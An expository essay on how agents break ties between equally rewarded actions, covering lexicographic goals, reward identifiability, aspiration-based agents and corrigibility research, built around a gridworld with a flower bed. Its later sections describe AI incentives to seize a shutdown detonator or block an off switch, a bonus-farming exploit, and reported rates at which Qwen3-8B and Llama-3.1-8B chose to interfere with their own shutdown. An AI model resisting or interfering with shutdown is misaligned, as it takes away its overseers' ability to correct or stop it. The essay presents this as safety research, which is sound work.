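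Another agent wants to spare the flowers but acts on this wish only when actions tie on reward. It goes right in the top-middle cell and down in the middle-left cell. An agent with the same Q* that wants to trample the flowers would take the other optimal action in each cell. An observer who knows only Q* and thinks the two wishes equally likely would give "right" a 50% chance in the top-middle cell. Learning the wish changes this to 100% or 0%, so independence fails. It fails only in those two cells, because from the start either move leaves both agents able to get what they want, and in the centre the agent is already standing on the flowers.

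The last agent has a habit from training of going right whenever "right" is among the tied moves. It walks along the top edge and never touches the flowers, as the agent with the wish might. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* gives evidence that people also tend to repeat earlier choices in a way that does not directly depend on past rewards.

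Whether the habit satisfies independence is debatable. One can regard it as a leftover of training that serves no aim, and then independence holds. But one can also argue that to have a goal is just to have a lasting disposition to bring about one outcome rather than another. The agent would then have the goal of going right, and independence would fail.

Suppose the designers once penalised the agent for stepping on the flowers and later removed the penalty, but the agent still kept to the edge out of habit. Knowing about the old penalty would help an observer predict the agent's route, even if the agent no longer had any goal concerning flowers. Independence is a claim about an agent's current goals, so a fair test must compare agents with the same training history.

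### When a steady bias is a goal

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. They usually think of a habit as a link between a stimulus and a response that forms through long training with rewards. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe the two standard tests for habits. Outcome devaluation makes the reward less desirable, for instance by letting a rat eat its fill of the food it works for. Contingency degradation breaks or reverses the connection between the response and the reward. If the animal keeps responding despite either change, researchers count the response as a habit.

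These tests need adjusting for ties. Participants in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* watched an agent walk the shortest path home two or eight times and then predicted whether it would take a newly opened shortcut. A habit strong enough to keep the agent on the old path would violate optimality. The habit in the grid is weaker, because it chooses only among tied moves, and the agent would abandon it if going right reduced its reward at all. The experimenter should therefore vary the flowers while keeping Q* fixed, because otherwise a new route might reflect new values.

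Three changes to the grid meet this condition:

- **Move the flowers.** Put the flower bed in the top-middle cell. All six shortest paths still tie, but the three that begin with a move to the right now cross the flowers.
- **Change the starting cell.** Leave the flowers in the centre and start the agent in the middle-left cell, which the agent with the habit never enters on its usual route.
- **Give the agent a use for planning.** Leave the flowers in the centre, but make the top-middle cell slippery, so that half of all attempts to go right from there end in the cell below. The slip costs no reward, because both cells are worth 0.9. An agent that wants to spare the flowers should now go down at the start, even though neither of its first moves touches them.

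The table gives the chance that each agent crosses the flowers. It includes a fourth agent with a simple reflex, which never steps onto flowers if a tied alternative exists and otherwise tosses a coin:

| Selection rule | Original grid | Flowers moved | New starting cell | Slippery cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Habit of going right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reflex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
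| Wish to spare the flowers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original grid, the habit, the reflex and the wish all look like concern for the flowers. Moving the flowers or the agent distinguishes the habit from the other two. The slippery cell distinguishes the reflex from the wish, because only the agent with the wish chooses an earlier move because of what it makes possible later. A bias that passes all three tests predicts the agent's behaviour as a goal does, and there seems to be little reason not to call it a goal.

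Moving the flowers is one case of a general test for agency. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, call a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on a strip of three squares goes right because the cheese is usually there. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse knew this, it would go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

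By this criterion a trained policy is usually not an agent on its own, because its parameters are frozen and it cannot adapt, but the policy together with its training process can be. If the agent in the garden can sense only its own position, it will fail the moved-flowers test even if its trainers chose its route to protect the flowers. The concern for the flowers then belongs to the larger system that includes the trainers.

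Researchers can also misread a failed test. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that incomplete devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Similarly, an agent that wants to spare the flowers but hasn't noticed that they have moved would look habitual. One remedy is to look for positive signs of habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained rats to make two responses, each with its own signal, that earned the same outcome. The rats kept responding after the outcome lost its value, and each signal still prompted its own response. A comparable sign in the grid would be a route that changed when the programmer reordered the list of actions but not when the gardener moved the flowers.

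The answer may also depend on whether one tests single moves or whole routes. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an experiment in which rats learned two action sequences. Devaluing an outcome did not affect the individual responses, but the rats performed the sequence that led to that outcome less often. An agent's move to the right could likewise be automatic while its choice of route was not.

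### Turning every tie-break into value

A defender of the screening-off argument can reply that the agent with the wish never really faced a tie. It valued the flowers a little, and we left this out when we calculated Q*. The mathematics allows this move for any deterministic optimal policy π. Choose a bonus ε > 0 and pay it whenever the agent does what π would do:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + ε if a = π(s), and r′(s, a) = r(s, a) otherwise

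The proof that π is now the only optimal policy takes two lines:

- From any state s, no policy can earn more than V*(s) + ε/(1 − γ), and π earns exactly this, because it is optimal for r and collects every bonus.
- A policy that may depart from π in some state risks losing the bonus there, so its value from that state is lower.

The new rewards leave no ties, so the new Q-values predict every act and independence rules out nothing further. We can also keep the new values as close to the old ones as we like by making the bonus small enough.

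The proof assumes that the agent keeps acting and collecting bonuses for ever. In the grid, the episode ends at the goal, so an agent could collect more bonuses by moving back and forth just in front of it. With ε above about 0.27, this would be worth more than finishing. Subtracting ε for every other action, instead of adding a bonus, avoids the problem, because π then receives no penalty and any other policy receives one from at least one state. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking (2022)* uses this kind of penalty on its own, with a reward of 0 for any action that a given policy might take and −1 for every other action. Any policy is optimal under the reward constructed for it in this way, and if it is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy.

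The redescription has limits. No bonus for particular actions can make a coin toss uniquely optimal, because if tossing the coin is optimal, always taking one of the tied actions is optimal too. Some goals also permit a set of policies that cannot be the optimal set for any reward function of this kind. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)* shows this using the fact that optimal policies can be mixed state by state. Suppose an agent is happy to go right in both the top-middle and middle-left cells of a grid, or down in both, but not right in one and down in the other. Any reward that makes both matching policies optimal also makes the mismatched ones optimal. A bonus can reproduce the policy the agent settles on, but not its indifference between the two matching policies.

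A more serious objection is that a redescription doesn't explain a policy if it would fit any policy equally well. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) face this problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where they score how strongly a system pursues a goal by how much better than chance they can predict its actions by assuming it pursues that goal with some degree of skill. A mouse that can go left or right scores log 2, about 0.69, if it always goes towards the cheese, and 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time. But if goals can refer to the mouse's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals defined over features of the world that exclude the actions, and they mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

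The same restriction helps with the flower bed, which could be in any of seven cells other than the start and the goal. A list of bonuses that reproduces the agent's route in one layout does not predict its route in the other six, whereas "spare the flowers" applies to all seven. But even goals about the world can be misleading. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, several squares gave the same high reward, and the optimal policy headed for the nearest ones because every step elsewhere carried a penalty. Its behaviour therefore looked like strong pursuit of a narrower goal, in which only the nearest squares counted.

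It might seem that we should just choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this isn't enough. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into a policy. At least three pairs fit any deterministic policy:

- The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises the next reward.
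- The reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimises the next reward.
- The reward is always 0, and the planner ignores it and follows the policy anyway.

Each pair of reward and planner takes little more to describe than the policy, so a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. Any plausible explanation also has a mirror image of similar complexity, with the opposite reward and a planner that seeks the worst result. An agent that spares the flowers could be trying to trample them and choosing the worst actions for that goal. The premise that the agent acts optimally rules this out, but that premise is an assumption. Observing the agent in more situations does not remove the problem, so the tests for a habit also rely on a convention. MacDermott and colleagues take their convention from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we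 may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

Under that convention, the ε-bonus does not rescue the screening-off argument in any useful sense. If Q* comes from a reward function we wrote down before watching the agent, the agent that spares the flowers is a counterexample. If we choose the bonuses to fit what the agent does, no deterministic agent can be a counterexample, but we need to know its acts before we can work out its values. A small penalty for stepping on the flowers would let us predict new acts, but only because it builds the agent's goal into the reward. It would also make the agent give up a little of the original reward to avoid the flowers, which an agent that consults its wish only at ties would never do.

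### Working back from acts to goals

Watching an agent may not reveal its reward function, because many reward functions have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which ones do. A new reward function can be built from any choice of a number Ψ(s) for each state, with 0 for the goal. Each optimal action gets an expected reward of Ψ(s) minus the discounted average of Ψ at the next state, and every other action gets less than the formula would give it. Ψ is then the new V*, and the optimal actions are unchanged.

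In the grid, let Ψ be 5 in every cell except the goal. Each optimal move then has a reward of 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, except for the move into the goal, which has a reward of 5. Moves away from the goal can have a reward of 0. An agent with these rewards has the same optimal policies as the original agent, but it receives a reward for each step toward the goal and values all eight non-goal cells equally, while the original agent receives a reward only on arrival.

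We can count how much remains unknown. A reward function for the grid assigns a number to each of the 22 legal moves from cells other than the goal. If the observer knows the layout and the discount factor, the results of Skalse and colleagues leave this many of those numbers free to vary:

| What the observer knows | Free numbers, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Q* | 0 |
| How often the agent makes each mistake, if it chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ*) for a known β | 8 |
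| Every optimal action in every cell | 18 |
| One deterministic optimal policy | 22 |

In the last two rows, the free numbers still have to satisfy some inequalities. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one because how often it makes each mistake depends on how much value the mistake loses. Each of the four ties gives the observer an equation, which removes one free number, while seeing that one action is better than another gives only an inequality.

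However, an observer can learn about a tie from behaviour only by seeing the agent take both actions. Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal agent takes every optimal action some of the time. If the agent always walks along the top edge, an observer who assumes this will conclude that going down is worse. Skalse and colleagues consider such errors mild when the aim is to find a good policy, because the inferred reward still doesn't make any bad action optimal. The error matters more to a gardener who wants to know whether the agent cares about the flowers. Skalse (2025) also says, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that an inferred reward can be wrong about someone's intentions and still be good enough for imitating them.

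Values can mislead an observer who takes them for rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. From a common state with reward 0, a person can try to reach a stepping stone with reward −1. From there, the person can move to a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the common state. If each attempt to reach the stepping stone succeeds with probability 1/15 and the goal's reward is 20, the best policy averages about 1.1 per step. The stepping stone has a high value because the goal comes next. When people's choices between single steps reflect these anticipated rewards, a standard method of learning rewards from choices returns the value function instead. An agent that maximises the learned function stays on the stepping stone for ever and averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

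Even Q* does not fully determine the reward function if rewards can depend on where an action leads. Going right from the start always leads to the top-middle cell, so a penalty of 100 for landing in the centre after that move has no effect on Q* or on any optimal policy. Suppose the gardener then builds a slide, so that going right from the start takes the agent straight to the centre. Without the penalty, going right is now worth 0.81 and going down is still worth 0.729, so the agent takes the slide and lands in the flowers, whereas an agent with the penalty goes down.

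The two agents had identical Q-values before the gardener built the slide, so no one could have told them apart by those values. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition rule changes, because a reward function that fits the old Q* perfectly can assign any expected reward to the actions whose consequences are new.

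## Secondary goals as tie-breakers

An agent that spares the flowers only when its best moves tie has a *lexicographic* preference, named after the way dictionaries order words. A dictionary compares the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. Similarly, the agent compares actions by reward and considers the flowers only if the rewards are equal. Bias ranks below gain in the same way, since it matters only between policies with equal gain.

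Give each option a pair of numbers, with the main goal first. Then (u₁, u₂) ranks above (v₁, v₂) if

u₁ > v₁, or u₁ = v₁ and u₂ > v₂

In the original grid, an edge path scores (0.729, 0) and a path over the flowers scores (0.729, −1), so the edge path is better. Much of the theory for a single reward carries over. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that in finite problems with discounting, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it is greedy for the lexicographic version of Q*.

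### The axiom that fails

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when an agent's preferences amount to maximising the average of a single number. The preferences apply to lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and must satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
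- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them it prefers.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and the lottery pA + (1 − p)C.

Lexicographic preferences satisfy the first three but not continuity. Suppose the agent now has to go from the middle-left cell to the middle-right cell, where it receives the reward of 1. The direct route takes two moves and crosses the flower bed, so it is worth 0.9. The shortest detour takes four moves and is worth 0.729. Add an imaginary bridge over the flowers that is as quick as the direct route:

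| Option | Reward | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| A: bridge | 0.9 | 0 |
| B: direct route | 0.9 | −1 |
| C: detour | 0.729 | 0 |

The agent ranks the bridge above the direct route, and the direct route above the detour. A lottery that gives the bridge with probability p and otherwise the detour has an average reward of 0.729 + 0.171p. That is below 0.9 for any p less than 1, so the agent prefers the direct route. At p = 1 it prefers the bridge, so no probability makes it indifferent between the lottery and the direct route. An agent that subtracts 0.1 for trampling the flowers values the direct route at 0.8, and is indifferent at p ≈ 0.415.

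Continuity is also called the Archimedean axiom, after the principle that enough copies of a small quantity will exceed any large one. The lexicographic agent violates this axiom because it would trample any number of flower beds to avoid even the smallest loss of reward.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what form preferences take without the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem, preferences satisfy the other three axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a list of numbers such that the agent compares lotteries lexicographically by their average lists. Adding continuity reduces the list to one number. Preferences only loosely determine the later numbers. For instance, adding five times the reward to the flower score changes no choice, because the agent looks at the flower score only when rewards are equal.

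A single utility function cannot always represent both a reward and a secondary goal that only breaks ties. Let the reward x be any number from 0 to 1, and let the flower score be 0 or −1. A utility function U would need a gap between U(x, −1) and U(x, 0) for every x, and none of these gaps could overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such U exists.

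*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. It proves that a goal can be expressed by a reward for each step, with a discount factor that may vary between steps, exactly when the goal satisfies the four axioms and a fifth about how preferences change when the same step is added before both options. A tie-breaking goal fails the fourth axiom, so no reward of this kind can express it.

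The failure may not show in any one environment. A penalty of 0.1 for entering the flower bed leads to the same route as the lexicographic preference in both the original grid and the new task. The routes differ when avoiding the flowers gives up some reward on the main task, but less than the penalty.

### The price test

To find out whether an agent treats the flowers as a tie-breaker or puts a value on them, the gardener can vary the price of avoiding them. Let w be the penalty for entering the flower bed. In the new task the agent enters it on the first move, so the penalty is not discounted, and the agent takes the detour when

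0.729 > 0.9 − w, or w > 0.171

A lexicographic agent never takes the detour at this discount factor. For other discount factors, the detour lowers the primary return by γ − γ³. This loss is only about 0.002 at γ = 0.999, but the lexicographic agent still doesn't take the detour.

| Agent | Avoiding the flowers is free (original grid) | It costs 0.002 | It costs 0.171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, fair coin at ties | avoids them half the time | crosses | crosses |
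| Flowers as tie-breaker | avoids | crosses | crosses |
| Penalty of 0.1 | avoids | avoids | crosses |
| Penalty of 0.2 | avoids | avoids | avoids |

The last three agents look the same in the first column, so someone who watched them only in the original grid might trust all three equally with the flowers.

A pure tie-breaker therefore affects behaviour only when actions are exactly tied, and it does so without reducing the value the agent expects from its primary goal. With continuously distributed rewards, the secondary goal almost never matters. Errors in estimated Q-values also reduce its influence by breaking ties. A secondary goal can violate the independence premise of the screening-off argument and still have very little influence over what an agent does.

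### Widening the tie

Designers can give the second goal more influence by treating near ties as ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that learns separate Q-values for each goal. In each state it keeps the actions whose value on the first goal is within a tolerance τ of the best. From these it keeps the actions within τ of the best on the second goal, and so on, and then picks at random from those left.

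Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between two actions. This has to mean the smallest non-zero difference, or a single exact tie would rule out every tolerance. A tolerance that small allows for errors in the estimates without letting the second goal override the first, but designers usually can't know the smallest difference in advance. For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the first goal is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 10τ at γ = 0.9.

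The bound is larger than τ because an agent can give up a little at every step. Suppose the agent in the middle-left cell knows the exact Q-values, has a tolerance of 0.18, and settles any remaining ties in the order up, left, down, right. Going up costs 0.171, which is within the tolerance, and spares the flowers, so it goes up. In the top-left cell, going right and going back down tie on reward, because the direct route is still available from the cell below. Both also allow the agent to spare the flowers, so it goes down. It then repeats these two moves for ever. It gives up 0.171 on every second step, and the discounted total is

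0.171 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.171/0.19 = 0.9

which is everything the task was worth. The random choice in the algorithm of Skalse and colleagues would eventually get the agent out of this loop.

Unlike a penalty, a tolerance also lets the agent give up as much to avoid unlikely damage as to avoid certain damage. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent would give up 0.171 to avoid certain damage to the flowers, but not to avoid a one in a million chance of damage. With a tolerance of 0.18, it would give up 0.171 in either case, because the second goal takes absolute priority within the tolerance.

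The right tolerance depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the detour loses 1.71 in value and a tolerance of 0.18 no longer allows it, although nothing in the garden has changed. *LPPG-RL* (2025) makes this criticism of several earlier methods, which need prior knowledge and repeated tuning to set their thresholds. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between slack measured from the best available value, as here, and an absolute threshold, such as accepting any action worth at least 0.7. An absolute threshold also depends on the units, and may accept every action in an easy environment and none in a hard one.

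### Putting safety first

If the second goal has so little influence, a designer might put safety first and make reward the tie-breaker. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) justifies a strict ranking by noting that common training methods combine all norms into a single learned score, which doesn't guarantee that obeying the off switch will outweigh doing the task when the two conflict. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also considers giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

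In the garden, an agent that puts the flowers first takes the detour however much reward it loses. Reward now matters only when actions are tied in risk, and exact ties in risk are also rare. Suppose the agent can stand still, and every visit to a cell beside the flower bed carries a one in a million chance of slipping into it. An agent that starts in a corner will stay there forever, since every way out passes through such a cell. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives the example of driving, which a strict rule against killing might forbid altogether because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

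Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be uncommon. If the agent were allowed some risk, it could leave its corner, but someone would have to decide how much risk to allow.

### Aiming for a target

Another way to make room for a second goal is to build an aspiration-based agent, which aims for a target instead of maximizing reward. The designer sets a number or range for the expected total reward, and the agent uses safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet it. Many policies usually do, so the agent can apply the criteria to a much larger set than when only the best policies qualify.

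Suppose the target for the journey across the garden is an expected return between 0.7 and 0.9. The direct route and the detour both qualify, and a criterion of sparing the flowers selects the detour. The agent can also adjust its target after each step to account for what has happened so far. This prevents losses from accumulating unnoticed, which is what happened to the agent that kept going up and down.

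But safety still comes second. If the target is between 0.8 and 0.9, no route that spares the flowers is good enough. The agent does the least harm to them by taking the direct route about 42% of the time and the detour otherwise, which gives an average of exactly 0.8. The design therefore relies on someone choosing a target that can be met safely, and it may be hard to know beforehand which targets can.

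An agent can also meet a target for an average in bad ways. If it is told to give a flower bed an average of one litre of water, it could give the bed ten litres with probability 1/10 and otherwise none. The safety criteria have to exclude such policies, so they need to cover every kind of harm that matters.

Targets can also make an agent's preferences violate independence. With a target of 0.8 to 0.9, the agent prefers the direct route to the detour, because the detour misses the target. This preference reverses if each option is replaced with a coin toss between that option and the direct route. The agent always tramples the flowers under the first lottery, but only half the time under the second, which meets the target with an average return of 0.8145. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for agents that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another, and show that such agents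 can also violate continuity.

### Indifference to shutdown

In other designs, the designer wants the tie itself. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) address the same kind of incentive in *Corrigibility*, and call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it.

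Utility indifference tries to remove the incentive by compensating the agent for being shut down. Let V_on be the expected utility of continuing to run, V_off the expected utility of being shut down, and p the probability that someone presses the button. The designer adds V_on − V_off to the agent's utility if it is shut down. Its overall expected utility is then

p(V_off + V_on − V_off) + (1 − p)V_on = V_on

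The probability p drops out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as building an agent that wants neither to prevent the switch from being pressed nor to cause it.

Because the agent is indifferent, any small loss decides what it does. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 and being shut down is worth 0, so the compensation for shutdown is 10. If blocking the button takes effort worth 0.001, the agent leaves the button alone. But if the cable to the button lies across its path, and going round would lose it 0.001, the agent drives over the cable. It acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) cites this as the main drawback, which Soares and colleagues had already identified.

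The compensation must also be accurate. If it is 9.99 instead of 10 and someone is certain to press the button, blocking the press gains the agent 0.01, which is well worth an effort of 0.001. If the compensation is slightly too high, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down.

### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls exact indifference a "knife edge", because making either option slightly better or worse creates a preference. Thornley instead proposes an agent whose lack of preference survives such changes, as in the small-improvement test. The proposed condition, POST, applies to *trajectories*, which are possible lives of the agent from start to shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Its preferences are therefore incomplete,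 unlike lexicographic preferences, which are complete but not continuous.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Under further conditions, POST implies that the agent never pays a cost to make one length more likely than another. For example, suppose it can leave its shutdown alone or interfere with it:

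| | Short run | Long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 10 points, probability 0.9 | 100 points, probability 0.1 | 19 |
| Interfere | 9 points, probability 0.1 | 99 points, probability 0.9 | 90 |

An agent that maximises its expected score interferes with its shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities of the two lengths and compares only runs of the same length. Interfering loses it a point whether the run is short or long, so it doesn't interfere. This also answers the worry that an agent trained to choose lengths at random would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. It chooses at random between trajectories of known length, but real choices involve uncertain lengths, where interfering usually lowers its score.

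Since an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, Thornley and colleagues have the agent repeat the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and reduce the reward for lengths it has already chosen often. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short run on its first two attempts has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again, and by about 1.11 if it switches. Since it can't remember what it chose, it can't take turns. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible given the length.

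They first tested this on simple agents in small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural-network agents and language models. On unseen tasks, Qwen3-8B's average probability of choosing the longer run fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% after. The trained model almost always chose the best option for each length.

A harder test in *Towards shutdownable agents* used 500 prompts with the same structure as the table above, in which interfering raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length:

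| Model | Average probability of interfering, before | After | Interfering is the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The training prompts contained no uncertain lengths, so this is generalisation, but it is incomplete because a model that samples its answers would still interfere in almost a third or a quarter of cases.

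The theory covers only interference with shutdown that lowers the agent's score. When interfering left the score unchanged, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent, and when interfering improved the score for each length, the model favoured it. The trained Llama model tended not to interfere even then, which is safer but isn't what the theory predicts. So if an advanced agent could resist shutdown without lowering its score, POST alone would not stop it.

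Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the design gives up the benefits of longer runs, in which the agent can often do more good. If a short run collects 1 coin and a long one collects 100, an agent that chooses between them with equal probability averages 50.5 coins, and the loss grows without limit as the long run improves. In the example with uncertain lengths, the agent's refusal to interfere reduces its expected score from 90 to 19. Thorstad compares the reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. Such a person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely.

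Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness only against what was possible in a run of the same length. They accept that this differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they chose it because an agent that prefers longer runs might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that agents without this preference can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues have left the experiment that would test this to future work.
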